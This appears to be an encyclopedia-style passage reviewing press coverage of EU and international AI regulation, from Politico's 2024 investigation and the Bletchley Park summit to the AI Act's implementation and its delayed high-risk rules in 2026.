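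The fullest account of what followed is *Can Anyone Control AI?* (Scott, Volpicelli and colleagues, 2024), an investigation that Politico published on 26 March 2024. The other four reporters were Mohar Chatterjee, Vincent Manancourt, Clothilde Goujard and Bordelon, so the European and American newsrooms collaborated on it. Politico interviewed more than three dozen politicians, officials, executives and others, and granted many of them anonymity.

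Part of the reporting covers a G7 meeting in Kyoto in October 2023. Věra Jourová, newly in charge of the Commission's digital policy, argued that other countries should follow the AI Act, with its bans and heavy fines. Nathaniel Fick, the chief American digital diplomat, wanted voluntary commitments from companies, backed by existing laws, and told people that the European law would burden business. A person who met Jourová said she had tried to convince them that Europe's rules were "the only game in town". A Western diplomat understood Fick to mean that the United States would not let the EU get its way.

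Scott and colleagues present this as a contest between binding European law and voluntary American promises. That is a little too neat, since Scott had earlier reported that the Commission drafted the voluntary code. When the G7 adopted its principles and code, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen welcomed them as "reflecting EU values", according to the consultancy APCO Worldwide. The reporters also describe social scoring as algorithms that track people's movements, but the Commission had proposed banning the rating of people's trustworthiness. The anonymous quotations usefully show how each side came across in private, but readers cannot judge the speakers' motives.

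The investigation opens at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit on AI safety in November 2023. RealClearWorld's *Can Anyone Control AI?* (2024) reproduces the scene, in which US vice-president Kamala Harris and Meta's Nick Clegg sit down in a tent and start "trying to save humanity". Sunak had warned that AI could bring catastrophe, whereas Harris stressed harms that affected people "right now". The Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) recalls that the group had led a coalition thanking her for doing so.

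China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, also attended, which Friends of Europe's *AI regulation* described as the most unusual thing about the event. China, the US and EU members signed the closing declaration, but it was voluntary. Politico later took a gloomy view of these efforts, at least in the headline *How the global effort to keep AI safe went off the rails* (Haeck, Bristow and Herrero, 2026).

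### Other ways to follow the AI Act

Politico had strong competition in covering the law itself. After the December deal, Geist, a Canadian law professor, introduced Luca Bertuzzi on his podcast as a journalist "widely regarded as the leading source" on the negotiations. Podcast hosts tend to flatter their guests, but IAPP also relied on Euractiv, the Brussels news organisation Bertuzzi then reported for, to explain how Spain, which was chairing the Council, was mediating with France and Germany. GZERO Media used Politico as its source on the angry MEP. Bertuzzi was probably the better guide to the talks and the changes to the text, while Politico offered more on the politics around them and on events outside Brussels.

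The Future of Life Institute's EU AI Act Newsletter is a short digest, issued every two weeks, that credits and summarises articles, studies and official documents. Issue 101 drew on both Politico and Euractiv. Readers get the main developments in one place without a Politico Pro subscription, but the institute, which chooses the items, also lobbies on the law. The newsletter relies on reporters at other organisations for most of its news.

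### The AI Act in 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can comply. Uuk counts more than twenty signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes or a withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the office planned to keep talking to companies first and use its formal powers if talks failed.

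The high-risk rules were also due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated. In the spring of 2026, Politico's Pieter Haeck reported that talks on a delay had collapsed after a dispute over whether machinery and medical devices should follow their own sector's laws instead. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the EU adopted it as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

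The amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Someone worried about another Dutch benefits scandal would object to the delay because they want the rules sooner. The core of the 2021 proposal was its duties for software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets benefits, and these are still a year away. The rules for the models behind ChatGPT, which the proposal left out, are already in force.
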